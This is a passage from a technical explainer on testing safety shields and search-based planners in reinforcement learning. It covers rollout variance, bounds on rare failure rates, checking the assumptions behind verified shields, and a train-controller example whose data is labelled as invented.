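| The choice flips between random seeds | Too few rollouts, or nearly equal actions | Repeat the search from the same state with more rollouts |
| The true simulator and measured returns don't help | Good actions are missing from the candidates | Score a known solution |

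Yin and colleagues report a clear case of the first symptom. Plans from one planner had a median predicted cost of 0.132 but a real cost of 0.535, and 35% of the planned movements were larger than any in the training data. Another planner using the same model had a predicted cost of 0.075 and a real cost of 0.081.

For the second symptom, the smaller sets of candidates should be subsets of the larger ones, so that only the number changes. *Relational Learning as World Modeling* (2026) does this with up to 64 action sequences. Going from 1 candidate to 64 raised the median return from −1.02 to −0.17 with the learned model and to 0.29 with the true simulator. But the median return also rose to −0.41 when the researchers shuffled the examples of behaviour the model relies on. Improvement with more candidates is therefore weak evidence that the predictions are good, unless a control like this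 improves much less.

A dangerous agent can look safe if its episode ends early, because it has fewer steps in which to act unsafely. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) corrects for this by dividing the number of unsafe steps by the episode's length. An agent with 2 unsafe steps out of 20 (10%) then scores worse than one with 4 out of 100 (4%). But an agent that never moves may score 0%, the best possible score. *OSGuard* (2026), a test for agents that operate computers, avoids this by counting a run as successful only if the agent completes the task and passes every safety check.

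Flipping choices are common when each action gets only a few rollouts. If an action's true success rate is p, the standard error of an estimate from N rollouts is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

If an action's true success rate is 30%, an estimate from four rollouts, the number VICS-R uses, has a standard error of 23 percentage points. Suppose a second action succeeds 50% of the time. With four rollouts each, the worse action scores higher 17% of the time, and the two tie 24% of the time. If the agent breaks ties at random, it picks the worse action 29% of the time, and two searches from the same state disagree 41% of the time. Reducing the standard error for the 30% action to 5 points takes 84 rollouts.

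### Rare failures

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Clean runs | Failure rate the test can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
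| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Zhao's tests of SSA-DRL used 50 runs. Even if none of 50 runs fails, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is almost 6%. One failure in n runs raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 runs.

The formula assumes independent runs that resemble real operation. Driving the same ten routes 30 times each gives less information than 300 different trips. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) raises the related problem that when agents earn the right to act unsupervised, their clean record comes from actions a person was reviewing.

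The limit may not hold if conditions change. With moderate sensor noise, Dimša and colleagues' adaptive planner hit no walls or victims in 250 missions, which gives an upper limit of 1.2% on the collision rate. With twice as much noise, it hit a wall or victim in 9 of 250 missions, or 3.6%.

### Testing a proved shield

A proof can rule out failures that are too rare for any practical test to find, but only while its assumptions hold, so the tester then needs to check those assumptions.

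In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a car can avoid collisions on a trip of any length. The proof covers a single straight lane and assumes that the car observes the road at least once every T seconds and can always brake with at least a stated force. But the simulator supplied for the study didn't match the written specification. Even after trying to fix the mismatches, Prebet and colleagues found many situations in which neural networks trained in that simulator would act unsafely.

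For the train in the earlier examples, the shield is safe only if the brakes can always slow the train at 0.7 m/s² or more. The tester can measure this directly. If 300 independent stops, in all kinds of weather and with different loads, all meet the requirement, the brakes probably fall short on fewer than 1% of stops. Sensor errors and control delays need similar tests.

The controller should also monitor these assumptions during operation. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) acknowledges that its shields have no defined behaviour once the world no longer matches their model. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a shield that detects broken assumptions while it runs and revises its rules.

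### An invented example

The results below are invented. A train controller makes the same 300 simulated trips in each version and has 200 milliseconds for each decision. The detailed simulator that runs the trips serves as the true simulator.

| Version (invented data) | Trips with speeding | On time | On time without speeding | Slowest decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 24 | 264 | 243 | 2 ms |
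| Policy and shield | 0 | 231 | 231 | 4 ms |
| Shield, with search only after a rejection | 0 | 255 | 255 | 150 ms |
| Shield, with search at every decision | 0 | 246 | 246 | 310 ms |
| The same, with the true simulator | 0 | 249 | 249 | Not timed |
| The same, with the true simulator and measured returns | 0 | 282 | 282 | Not timed |

The shield stops the speeding but makes more trains late. Searching only after a rejection recovers most of the lost punctuality. Compared with the shield alone, it makes 33 late trips punctual and 9 punctual trips late, an imbalance that would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0003).

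Searching at every decision misses the 200-millisecond deadline and does not improve on the limited search. Of the 33 trips where only one of the two methods is on time, the full search is on time in 12 and the limited search in 21 (p = 0.16). Using the true simulator hardly changes the full search's results, but using measured returns as leaf values raises its number of on-time trips to 282, so the leaf value estimates are the main problem.

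These results support limiting the search to moments when the shield rejects a command. If the limited search had been on time in only 234 trips, the operator could drop it, because the simple replacement rule would do about as well. If the full search, which runs at every decision, had completed 282 trips within the deadline, the operator should keep it. As things stand, the designer should retrain the leaf value and test the full search again on 300 new trips, because a version tuned on the old trips would look better on them than it really is.
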